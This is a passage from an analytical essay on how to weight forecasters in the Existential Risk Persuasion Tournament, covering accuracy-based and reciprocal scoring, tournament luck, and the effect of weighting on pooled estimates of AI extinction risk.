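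Some of the misses were large. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected slower progress, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

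Subject knowledge didn't always help. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

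Not every set of forecasts was too slow. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, checked a survey's predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and fairly close on two benchmarks of computer use and programming. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. After reading a few dozen respondents' explanations, Epoch AI's analyst suggested two main causes: respondents overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores, and they did not extrapolate from existing benchmark trends.

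## Does weighting by short-run accuracy move the AI extinction estimate?

The XPT participants who did best on the 38 resolved questions appear to have been about as worried about long-run risks as those who did worst. The Forecasting Research Institute correlated short-run accuracy with forecasts of various risks by 2100. Every coefficient was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by this kind of accuracy would therefore barely change the pooled estimate of AI extinction. It is less clear whether better forecasters hold the same views about AI as everyone else, because luck strongly affects a score based on 38 questions.

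### Risk forecasts from the best and worst scorers

The institute also divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and plotted each quarter's median risk forecast with a 95% bootstrap interval. To compute such an interval, an analyst draws thousands of random samples from the quarter, each with replacement and the same size as the quarter, and records each sample's median. The middle 95% of these medians form the interval.

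Plotting the quarters is a useful check because a correlation only measures a steady trend. If forecasters in the most and least accurate quarters were very worried and those in the middle half were not, the correlation could be zero, yet the top quarter's pooled forecast would still be well above the overall one. The institute's finding that accuracy "did not consistently align with any particular position on long-term risks" covers this possibility too, at least loosely.

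The text of the institute's summary gives neither the coefficient for AI extinction nor the four medians, but we can estimate how precise the medians are. Each quarter of the participants has about 40 people. If their log-odds are normally distributed with an SD of 2.5, the standard error of their median is about 1.25 × 2.5/√40, or 0.5. A quarter with a median of 1% would then have a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.6%, and two quarters' medians would have to differ about fourfold to be significantly different. A correlation of 0.15 between accuracy and log-odds would typically make the top quarter's median only 2.6 times the bottom quarter's, so a correlation of that size could easily be undetectable in the plot.

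The correlation coefficient also depends on the scale used for the forecasts. The few people who gave very high forecasts had a large influence on the result if the institute correlated accuracy with raw probabilities, but little more than anyone else if it used ranks. When forecasts are pooled as log-odds, the relevant correlation is between accuracy and log-odds, and it may differ somewhat from the other two.

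The experts were also much more worried about AI than the superforecasters, so a large gap in accuracy between the two groups would by itself have produced a correlation between accuracy and AI extinction forecasts. But the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 SDs apart in accuracy. Suppose half the participants are superforecasters who say 0.38%, half are experts who say 3%, and one group is more accurate by the full 0.18 SDs. The two forecasts are 2.1 log-odds units apart, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.18 × 2.1 = 0.09. Dividing by a forecast SD of 2.5 log-odds units gives a correlation of 0.04.

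Any larger correlation would have to come from differences within the groups, which an overall coefficient can hide. For example, the more accurate superforecasters might have been less worried than their peers and the more accurate experts more worried than theirs, in which case the two patterns could cancel out. The institute's summary doesn't give separate correlations for each group, and one for the AI experts alone would be very imprecise. Only 29 of them gave a final forecast of AI extinction by 2100, and with so few people a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant.

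### The data are public, but the weighted pool is not

Other researchers could look into this, because the individual forecasts are available. The Forecasting Research Institute's online repository, *xpt-lib*, contains the anonymised data and code behind the original tournament report. It includes the participants' forecasts, files that identify superforecasters and experts by anonymous ID, and each expert's specialty. It also records the stage at which participants submitted each forecast, so an analyst could compare forecasts from before and after the debates. The institute has released a separate package, *aggutils*, for pooling probabilities.

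To build an accuracy-weighted pool, an analyst would add the 38 outcomes, score everyone's forecasts against them, turn the scores into weights, and apply the weights to the AI extinction forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such a pool with continuous weights. The closest thing is the median for the most accurate quarter in the institute's plot, which pools only the top scorers.

The analyst would still have to choose which stage's forecasts to use. First-stage scores would cover more of the experts, about half of whom later dropped out, while last-stage scores would reflect what people had learned from their teammates. If she used final forecasts both to score people and to measure their beliefs, teamwork could also create a correlation between short-run accuracy and extinction forecasts. A persuasive teammate might improve the whole team's forecasts of hydrogen costs and also lower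 its forecasts of extinction, and the analyst would then count one person's influence several times.

### How far could the pool move?

The covariance identity gives a good idea of the answer without the full calculation. It needs a starting estimate, the spread of the weights, the spread of beliefs and the correlation between the two. For the 156 participants with non-zero forecasts of AI extinction, the log-odds pool is an annual risk of 0.0055%, or about 0.43% by 2100. If beliefs have an SD of 2.5 log-odds units, weighting changes the 0.43% as follows:

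| Correlation between weight and belief | Pool if the weights' SD is half their mean | Pool if the weights' SD equals their mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.36% | 0.30% |
| 0 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 0.05 | 0.46% | 0.49% |
| 0.15 | 0.52% | 0.62% |

The weights in the right-hand column are quite unequal. For example, dropping half the participants and weighting the rest equally gives weights whose SD equals their mean. Even with weights this unequal, a correlation of 0.05 raises the pooled estimate by only 0.06 percentage points. A correlation of 0.15, about the largest that would not be statistically significant in a group this size, multiplies the odds by less than 1.5. If the SD of beliefs is 4 rather than 2.5, as the most extreme forecasts suggest, the same correlation multiplies the odds by 1.8.

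Even if the weights had nothing to do with participants' beliefs, they would typically shift the odds by 10% to 20%, up or down, by chance. An analyst could measure this effect by shuffling the scores among the participants many times and recomputing the pooled estimate after each shuffle. If the real weights moved the estimate no further than most of the shuffled ones, she would have no reason to prefer the weighted estimate.

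The choice of pooling method and the treatment of zero forecasts each change the estimate by more than accuracy weights would, even with a correlation of 0.15 and the steeper weights. The median of the same 156 forecasts is about 1.0%, compared with 0.43% for the log-odds pool. The log-odds pool leaves out the seven people who answered exactly zero. Counting each of their answers as one in a billion lowers it to 0.22%.

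### How strong a relationship could the data miss?

Skill and beliefs about risk could be related even if their correlation in this sample is near zero. With 169 people, a sample correlation must differ from zero by more than about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.15, the institute would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require a true correlation of about 0.21. Dropouts and missing answers weaken the test, and with 120 people the threshold for significance rises to 0.18.

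The institute tested several risks and found nothing significant for any of them. These tests are far from independent, because they all used the same accuracy scores and people who worry about one catastrophe probably tend to worry about others. Together they therefore support the result less than the same number of independent tests would.

Measurement error adds to the difficulty. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between people rather than from luck or momentary variation. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then

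observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose the accuracy score has a reliability of 0.3 and the extinction forecast 0.8. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.3 × 0.8, which is 0.49. A true correlation of 0.3 would therefore appear as about 0.15, and the institute would fail to detect it about half the time.

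Both reliabilities are assumptions. The value for extinction forecasts is below 1 because someone who says 0.1% one month might say 0.3% the next without learning anything new. The reliability of the accuracy score matters more here and depends on the number of questions and how much participants really differ in skill.

### Luck in forecasting tournaments

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, used simulations to study how well a tournament can identify its best forecasters. His model has 100 events, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each contestant has a typical error, σ. If σ is 0.1 and an event's true probability is 35%, the contestant forecasts either 25% or 45%, with equal chances. Her score is the sum of her squared errors over all the events, so lower is better.

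The better of two contestants usually wins, but far from always. A contestant with a σ of 0.1 beats one with a σ of 0.15 about 78% of the time, and one with a σ of 0.2 about 92% of the time. If the questions are independent, cutting their number from 100 to 38 would lower these chances to roughly 68% and 81%.

Aldous then simulated 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won.

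This happens because the best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and there are enough of them that some get very lucky. For example, suppose all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26 with an SD of about 1, so she has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With dozens of people like her in the tournament, at least one almost certainly will.

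The paradox largely disappears when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. With errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better contestants were more likely to win, though the winners still weren't concentrated among the very best. Aldous also notes that his contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters share much of their evidence and tend to err in the same direction. He tried a version in which half the contestants guess too high and half too low. When more or fewer events happened than the true probabilities implied, some of the biased contestants did better than the most accurate ones. The XPT could have a similar problem, since people who habitually expect little to happen score well in a run of quiet years.

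These results are a good argument against relying on a tournament's winner or its top few finishers. They are a weaker argument against using everyone's scores, because a ranking can be unreliable at the top and still informative overall. We can use Aldous's model to check this. Over n questions, a contestant with error σ scores on average nσ² worse than a perfect forecaster, and luck adds a variance of about 0.67nσ² to that gap. If we ignore his rule that forecasts must stay between 0 and 1, the reliability of the scores is as follows:

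| Range of contestants' errors | 100 questions | 38 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Even in the field where the best contestants never won, the scores measured skill fairly well across all 300 people. They are much less reliable when contestants are closer in ability, as the XPT forecasters probably were, since the organisers had selected both groups for some kind of competence. Several features of the 38 questions probably lower the reliability further, including the number of rare events and the possible overlap between deadlines. The assumed value of 0.3 may therefore be too high.

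With a reliability of 0.8 for extinction forecasts, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.22 if the accuracy measure has a reliability of 0.58, and about 0.42 if it has a reliability of 0.16. The institute's result can rule out a very strong relationship between general forecasting skill and views on AI extinction, but not a moderate one in either direction.

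The attenuation formula doesn't help anyone weight the forecasts today. It estimates how strongly beliefs would correlate with skill if we could measure skill perfectly, but it doesn't identify the more skilled participants. Any weights have to come from the noisy scores, which limits how far weighting can move the pooled forecast. More resolved questions would make the scores more reliable. If 38 questions give a reliability of 0.3, it would take about 133 similar questions in total to reach 0.6.

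### Weighting by the AI questions alone

An overall score may also combine two opposite relationships. People who expected fast AI progress did well on the AI questions, and they may also have been more worried about extinction. People who expected little change did well on many of the other questions, and may have been less worried. Suppose 8 of the 38 questions are about AI, and accuracy on them has a correlation of 0.3 with extinction forecasts. For the other 30 questions, suppose that the correlation is −0.15. If all the questions count equally and scores on them are independent, the correlation for the overall score is

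(0.3 × √8 − 0.15 × √30) / √38 = 0.004

These numbers are invented, but they show why someone might weight people only by their accuracy on AI and ignore their accuracy on hydrogen costs. That approach has some support. Budescu and Chen found that many economic forecasters who improved the crowd's predictions on one subject made them worse on another.

Bayes' rule can turn the probabilities the two groups gave the four AI outcomes into weights. Someone who initially trusts the groups equally should afterwards trust them in proportion to the probabilities they gave to what happened.

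If the outcomes are independent, the ratio is about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they count as a single event, the ratio of the experts' average probability to the superforecasters' is about 2.5 to 1, slightly less than the geometric mean of the four ratios.

Here is the effect on a pool of the two groups' medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts:

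| Weight of experts to superforecasters | Mean of log-odds | Mean of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 2.5 to 1 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 65 to 1 | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The log-odds pool is the natural comparison with the earlier figures. But if we treat the groups as rival forecasters, one of which is right, Bayes' rule gives a weighted mean of their probabilities. With either method, weighting by accuracy on the AI questions raises the estimate more than weighting by general accuracy would. The estimate can't exceed 3%, because it always lies between the two groups' medians. Increasing the ratio from 65 to 1 to 1,000 to 1 would raise it very little.

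This is an illustration rather than a serious estimate, partly because the four outcomes are closely related, so the true ratio is probably much closer to 2.5 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

Another problem is that we chose the four outcomes for the weighting after we knew the results, and they stand out because AI did surprisingly well on them. Using the two climate questions instead would have given the superforecasters more weight. The choice is defensible because AI questions are obviously more relevant to AI extinction, but a fair test would include every resolved AI question, not just the most surprising ones, and would specify the method in advance.

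Relying on group averages may be the most serious weakness. As a group, the experts were more accurate on these questions and more worried about extinction, but the accurate experts may not have been the worried ones. Perhaps those who expected rapid progress on mathematics benchmarks were not very worried about extinction, and those who feared it had predicted the benchmarks no better than the superforecasters. Giving the whole group more weight would then give the worried experts more influence because of their colleagues' accuracy. An analyst could use the public data to correlate each person's probabilities for these outcomes with their extinction forecast, which would be much better evidence than comparing groups.

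Individual scores could look more reliable than they are, because people who expected fast progress on one benchmark probably expected it on the others. Their scores on the four questions would therefore agree closely, but that agreement might mean only that each question measured the same expectation about the speed of AI. Weighting by these scores would then give more influence to people who had been right about that speed.

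That belief is only part of the case for a high extinction forecast, since rapid progress makes dangerous systems possible sooner but doesn't settle whether they would kill everyone. In the survey after the tournament, an equal log-odds pool of the two groups' medians rises from 0.7% to 2.5% on the supposition that artificial general intelligence has arrived by 2070. So correcting everyone's expectations about speed could move the estimate more than shifting weight towards the people who got the speed right. The four outcomes don't show that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070, so they justify only part of that increase.

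Better evidence should arrive when the next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on machine superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The outcome will therefore favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he doesn't.

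## How does scoring people on predicting others work, and does it identify accurate forecasters?

Forecasts can't be scored for accuracy until their questions resolve, and the next wave of XPT questions doesn't resolve until 2030. Reciprocal scoring avoids this wait by scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, which are available as soon as everyone has answered. There is good evidence that it encourages careful forecasting. The evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also accurate is more limited, and comes mainly from questions that resolved within a few months.

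### How the scoring works

In the XPT's version, a participant first gives her own probability for an event, then predicts the median forecast of a group, such as the superforecasters. Once everyone has answered, the organisers compute the group's median and score her on how far her prediction was from it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. In its version, which leaves out the first step, forecasters split into two teams and each person predicts only the other team's median.

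For rare events, scores depend heavily on how the organisers measure the distance between a prediction and the group's median. Suppose the median is 1%, and one person predicted it would be 0.01% while another predicted 5%. In percentage points, the first person is closer, with an error of 0.99 against 4. In log-odds, the second person is closer, with an error of 1.7 against 4.6. For rare events, a score in percentage points therefore barely penalises people for guessing far too low.

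### Three forecasters and a prize

To show why people might answer such questions honestly, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't consult each other, and they win a large prize only if all three give the same answer.

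An *equilibrium* is a set of answers in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. This game has three: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. If Bob expects the others to say 0, he will lose the prize by doing the modelling and reporting its result. So the prize alone rewards people for agreeing, even if they put little work into their answers.

Karger and colleagues remove the two low-effort equilibria with three assumptions:

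- Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does.
- The prize is large enough to be worth the work.
- Everyone believes that people who work hard will arrive at the same answer.

Bob can then win only by doing the work himself, and so can Charlie. Neither has to know who the hard worker is.

The third assumption is doubtful for AI extinction, since people who spent months on the question ended up orders of magnitude apart. The argument also relies on the all-or-nothing prize. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend paying people according to their squared distance from the other team's median. One hard worker can't move the median of a large team, so if everyone but Anna says 0, both medians are 0 and saying 0 still earns the most. In practice, participants probably avoid this because most of them care about being right and have to explain their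 answers to teammates.

### A model of the best answer

Their second argument is a model in which everyone cares at least a little about the truth. Let θ be the true quantity, f a person's forecast and f̄ the average of other people's forecasts. If she spends effort e, at a cost of C(e), she gets a piece of evidence θᵢ that is right on average and has a variance of 1/e. She tries to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

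where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the strength of the prize for matching others. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = (α × E[θ | θᵢ] + π × E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π)

Here E[θ | θᵢ] is her best estimate of θ given her evidence, and E[f̄ | θᵢ] is her best estimate of what others will say. The 2021 text omits the division by α + π, but the appendix to the 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues includes it.

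Her best forecast is therefore a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she expects others to say. In the model these are the same number, because everyone's evidence is right on average and her own evidence is her best guide to both, so she should report what she thinks is true.

The prize also encourages effort. With many forecasters, f̄ is very close to θ, so her expected penalty is (α + π)/e. If each unit of effort is as bad for her as a penalty of c, her total expected loss is (α + π)/e + ce, which is smallest when e = √((α + π)/c). A prize with π = 3α therefore doubles her effort compared with no prize.

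But if she expects other people to be wrong, the prize distorts her answer. Suppose she believes that pandemics will kill 500 million people but expects the others to say 200 million. Her best answer is 350 million if π = α and 275 million if π = 3α. A larger prize encourages more effort but also moves her forecast further from what she believes.

The XPT avoided this distortion by asking for beliefs and predictions separately and paying only for the predictions.

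### Bias, private information and collusion

Karger and colleagues suggest countering shared bias by recruiting forecasters with such strong records that nobody has a reason to expect them to share a bias. In their 2022 proposal, they add that the method works only if neither team can guess which way the other leans. This condition is hard to meet for AI extinction because, by the end of the XPT, participants had argued with the other camp for weeks and roughly knew its views.

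Scoring people on predicting others can also discourage them from using private information. To score well, someone who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

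This calculation applies to facts that people haven't come across, not to arguments that everyone has heard and most have rejected. If such an argument about AI is correct, someone paid to predict the group's forecasts gains nothing by accepting it.

Two friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance and skip the research. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring the discussions, and scoring people against several teams or against randomly chosen members of other teams. They would also require visible contributions to team discussions and hold competitions for the best explanations to discourage laziness.

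They tried the method in August 2020 with two teams, totaling 22 accurate forecasters, who predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 possible policies. The teams could not communicate with each other, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

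The forecasters agreed closely, but their forecasts were too low. Their median for US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

### Testing the incentive

Karger and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on questions with known answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Each person gave five percentiles for each quantity.

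In one group, the researchers promised $100 to each of the five people with the best Brier scores. In a second group, the same prizes would go to the five people who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people chosen at random would each win $100. Another 17 participants were superforecasters, who competed for separate accuracy prizes.

The main measure was the squared error of each person's 50th percentile. The secondary measure added up the squared errors of all five percentiles. The researchers expressed both in SDs relative to the control group's mean, so lower is better:

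| Group | People | Median error, 50th percentile only | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Even the control group's median is below zero, because a few people with very large errors raised its mean.

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups scored almost the same (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal group did clearly better than the control group (p = 0.001). On the secondary measure, the Brier group had a small but significant lead over the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). This lead may not reflect better forecasting, because the secondary measure favours narrow ranges, and a person can minimise her expected error by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The Brier group's typical ranges were narrower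 than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

Paying people to predict superforecasters' forecasts made them about as accurate as paying them to predict actual outcomes, at least over less than four weeks. Effort is probably part of the reason. The median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey in the reciprocal group, 41 in the Brier group and 37 in the control group.

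This is evidence about an incentive, but weighting requires evidence about individual forecasters. If a company pays two sales teams under different schemes and both sell the same amount, it learns that the schemes work equally well, but not who its best salespeople are. To identify the best forecasters, the researchers would have had to check whether the people closest to the superforecasters were also closest to the truth. They did not report this correlation. The 2022 proposal nevertheless cites this research when it describes the two kinds of score as highly correlated in the short run.

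### Are people near the crowd more accurate?

Most evidence about individuals comes from a related method, *proxy scoring*. It scores a person's own forecast p by its squared distance from the crowd's pooled forecast c, or (p − c)², so nobody has to predict other people's forecasts.

A variant called the *expected Brier score* averages the Brier scores a forecaster would get if the event did and didn't happen, weighted by the crowd's probabilities for those outcomes. If she gives the event probability p and the crowd gives it c, her expected score is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). The second term is the same for everyone, so when everyone answers the same questions, this score gives the same ranking as (p − c)² alone.

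Witkowski and colleagues introduced proxy scoring in 2017. According to a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein, Witkowski's team scored people on 30 questions and then compared pairs of forecasters on other questions. The person with the better proxy score was more accurate in about 65% of the pairs. If proxy scores and accuracy are both normally distributed, this implies a correlation of about 0.45 between them.

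*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) found a similar relationship in an experiment before the 2020 US election. In the experiment, 175 people forecast 11 political, economic and public health events five times, starting about three months before most of them resolved. People's average proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with their Brier scores on the same events.

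That figure overstates how well proxy scores would work as weights. If the crowd happens to be right about an event, everyone who agreed with it gets both a good proxy score and a good Brier score. The researchers therefore split the 11 events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways, and compared proxy scores on one group with accuracy on the other. The average correlation fell to about 0.44, almost as high as the correlation between accuracy on the first group and accuracy on the second.

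Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed a larger dataset, covering 515 people from the Good Judgment Project and questions that stayed open for a median of 81 days. Proxy scores had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on the same questions and 0.60 with accuracy on different ones. For comparison, the correlation between accuracy on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half was 0.74, while a composite of intelligence tests had a correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy. With only each person's first forecast on a question, the correlation between proxy scores and accuracy on different questions was still 0.52.

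The attenuation formula can correct these figures for noise. The proxy scores had a reliability of 0.81 and the accuracy scores 0.74, so a correlation of 0.60 implies an underlying correlation of 0.60/√(0.81 × 0.74), or about 0.77. Closeness to the crowd is therefore a good but imperfect measure of skill on geopolitical questions over a few months.

The relationship between proxy scores and accuracy could weaken if forecasters knew that their proxy scores mattered. The Good Judgment Project rewarded its forecasters for accuracy, and the good ones ended up near the crowd because they and the crowd were both near the truth. If the organisers had rewarded closeness to the crowd instead, a poor forecaster could have improved her score by copying the crowd's forecasts.

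Proxy scores also seem to be better at identifying bad forecasters than at ranking good ones. In the pre-election experiment, a single person with a top proxy score was roughly as accurate as the average of a large random group, but groups of top scorers were no more accurate than large random groups. Himmelstein and colleagues concluded that the main benefit was screening out people who make large errors. The XPT's organisers had already selected participants for their records or expertise, so there were probably fewer such people to screen out.

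### Are people who can predict the crowd more accurate?

The XPT's scores depend on predictions of other people's forecasts, which psychologists call *metapredictions*. Fewer studies have tested metapredictions. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, conclude that they can measure forecasting talent while giving people a reason to answer honestly.

Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the XPT's format, in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*. Participants made their own forecasts, then predicted the forecasts of the average forecaster and of superforecasters. Helmer and colleagues found a "strong connection" between the accuracy of people's metapredictions and the accuracy of their own forecasts. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports on 894 people who made both forecasts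 and metapredictions. Measures based on other people's forecasts needed less data to identify good forecasters than scores based on outcomes did.

These results are encouraging, but they come from experiments on events that resolve soon enough for researchers to check. To predict superforecasters' forecasts of the oil price three weeks from now, a participant mostly has to predict the price itself, because the superforecasters will look at the same data and reach similar conclusions. On AI extinction, a participant could predict the superforecasters' median well just by knowing how sceptical they are.

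Researchers can also measure skill without using a crowd's opinion of each event. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores on the test explain 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. The top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate as superforecasters.

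One of the tasks measures how well people update a probability on new evidence, and another tests whether they realise that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10. According to a blog post about an earlier version, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variance, and adding the forecasting questions raised this to more than 60%. Like proxy scores, that version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Even with the newer version, a third of superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile.

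XPT participants could take such a test now, which would give each a third score that doesn't depend on the 38 resolved questions or on what the other participants think. But the test's record in identifying accurate forecasters also comes from questions about the near future.

### Why a crowd can be a better yardstick than the outcome

Comparing people's forecasts with a crowd's could reveal more about their skill than comparing them with what happened, because a single outcome is a very noisy guide to an event's probability.

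Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%. One forecaster says 30% and another says 50%. If we score both on their squared distance from some target t, the second forecaster's penalty exceeds the first's by

(0.5 − t)² − (0.3 − t)² = 0.16 − 0.4t

When t is the outcome, it equals 0 or 1. The better forecaster wins by 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and loses by 0.24 if it does. She wins by 0.04 on average, but the standard deviation of her margin is 0.18, so her expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions like this one.

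When t is the crowd's forecast, it stays much closer to 30%. If the crowd is right on average and its error has an SD of 10 percentage points, the better forecaster still wins by 0.04 on average, but the SD of that margin falls to 0.04, so four questions are enough to identify the better forecaster.

This advantage disappears if the crowd is biased. Suppose it consistently says 45%. The gap is then 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02, so the worse forecaster scores better every time. Adding more questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Scoring against outcomes would eventually rank the same forecasters correctly.

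Averaging many people's forecasts doesn't remove this kind of error. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed that the benefit of averaging depends on how biased people's judgements are and how independent they are of each other. They also found that a simple average can fail to beat a single forecaster if that forecaster wasn't chosen at random from the crowd.

The XPT's questions show how bias could affect the scores. Both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. After AI succeeded, a forecast of 40% would have earned a Brier score of 0.36 and a forecast of 5% a score of 0.90, where lower is better. Proxy scoring would have ranked the 5% forecast higher because it was closer to the crowd's. One miss could be bad luck, but both groups also underestimated AI on the three benchmarks.

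Budescu and Chen's contribution weights have almost the opposite effect to proxy scores. Someone who always agrees with the crowd gets a perfect proxy score but no contribution weight. Nobody can compute these weights for extinction, because they require known outcomes.

One method of correcting for a biased crowd, *surrogate scoring*, assumes that the crowd's forecast is biased and estimates that bias before scoring people against the forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, across 14 datasets, surrogate scores matched people's accuracy on the same questions slightly better than proxy scores did.

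Another approach uses metapredictions to correct the crowd's answer. As Scientific American's *Hive Mind* explains, an ignorant majority can outvote a few people with specialised knowledge. The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec and colleagues therefore choose the answer that is more popular than people expected. If 40% of people answer no, but on average they expected only 20% to, the method picks no, even though most said yes. The reasoning is that people who know something unusual often know that most others will disagree.

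Reciprocal scoring with separate questions is fairer to dissenters than proxy scoring, because someone who thinks the superforecasters are badly wrong about AI can still get a perfect score by predicting their median exactly. But that score reflects how well she understands the superforecasters, and it's unclear whether we can learn much from it about her own forecast.

### The missing test within the XPT

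The XPT asked the same people to forecast events and to predict others' forecasts, so its data could show directly whether those who predicted others well were also accurate about events. But there appears to be no published correlation between participants' reciprocal scores and their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares accuracy with beliefs about long-run risks and doesn't mention reciprocal scores.

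This gap is important by the standard that Karger and colleagues set before the tournament. In their 2022 proposal, they advised treating such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies for objective metrics", and would give the scores credibility only if they proved useful, for example by helping to predict real outcomes.

The test would be informative even with only 38 questions. Suppose the underlying correlation between the two skills is 0.77, as in the Good Judgment Project data. If the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3 and the reciprocal scores 0.8, the expected correlation in the XPT is 0.77 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.38. An analyst would almost certainly detect this, because it is well above the significance threshold of about 0.15.

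The true figure is probably lower than 0.38. The Good Judgment Project data compared people's own forecasts with the crowd's, on the same kind of questions used to measure accuracy. In the XPT, participants predicted others' answers to long-run questions, but the accuracy scores come from short-run questions. Still, a correlation near zero would be good evidence that the relationship seen in geopolitical forecasting doesn't extend to the XPT's reciprocal scores.

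## Does weighting by skill at predicting others move the AI extinction estimate?

Giving more weight to XPT participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts lowers the pooled estimate of AI extinction several-fold, because they thought it considerably less likely than everyone else did. Weighting by short-run accuracy moves the estimate much less. It is hard to tell whether the lower estimate deserves more trust, since people can predict others' forecasts well through good judgement, but also by knowing the other participants well or already agreeing with them.

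### Forecasts from the best predictors

Hadshar compares the top fifth of reciprocal scorers, 16 superforecasters and five AI experts, with everyone in their groups. These are the median forecasts:

| Question | Group | Everyone | Top fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2050 | Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.002% | 15 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | AI experts | 1.1% | 0.08% | 14 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 4.3 |
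| AI extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 1.2 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |

The AI experts' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but only 2.7 times if we count only the top scorers. The top experts' median is also lower than that of superforecasters as a whole. Averaging the two groups' medians in log-odds, with equal weight, gives 1.1% for all forecasters in the two groups and 0.15% for the top scorers. Someone who thought that only half of this shift reflected better judgement could use the midpoint on the log-odds scale, 0.40%.

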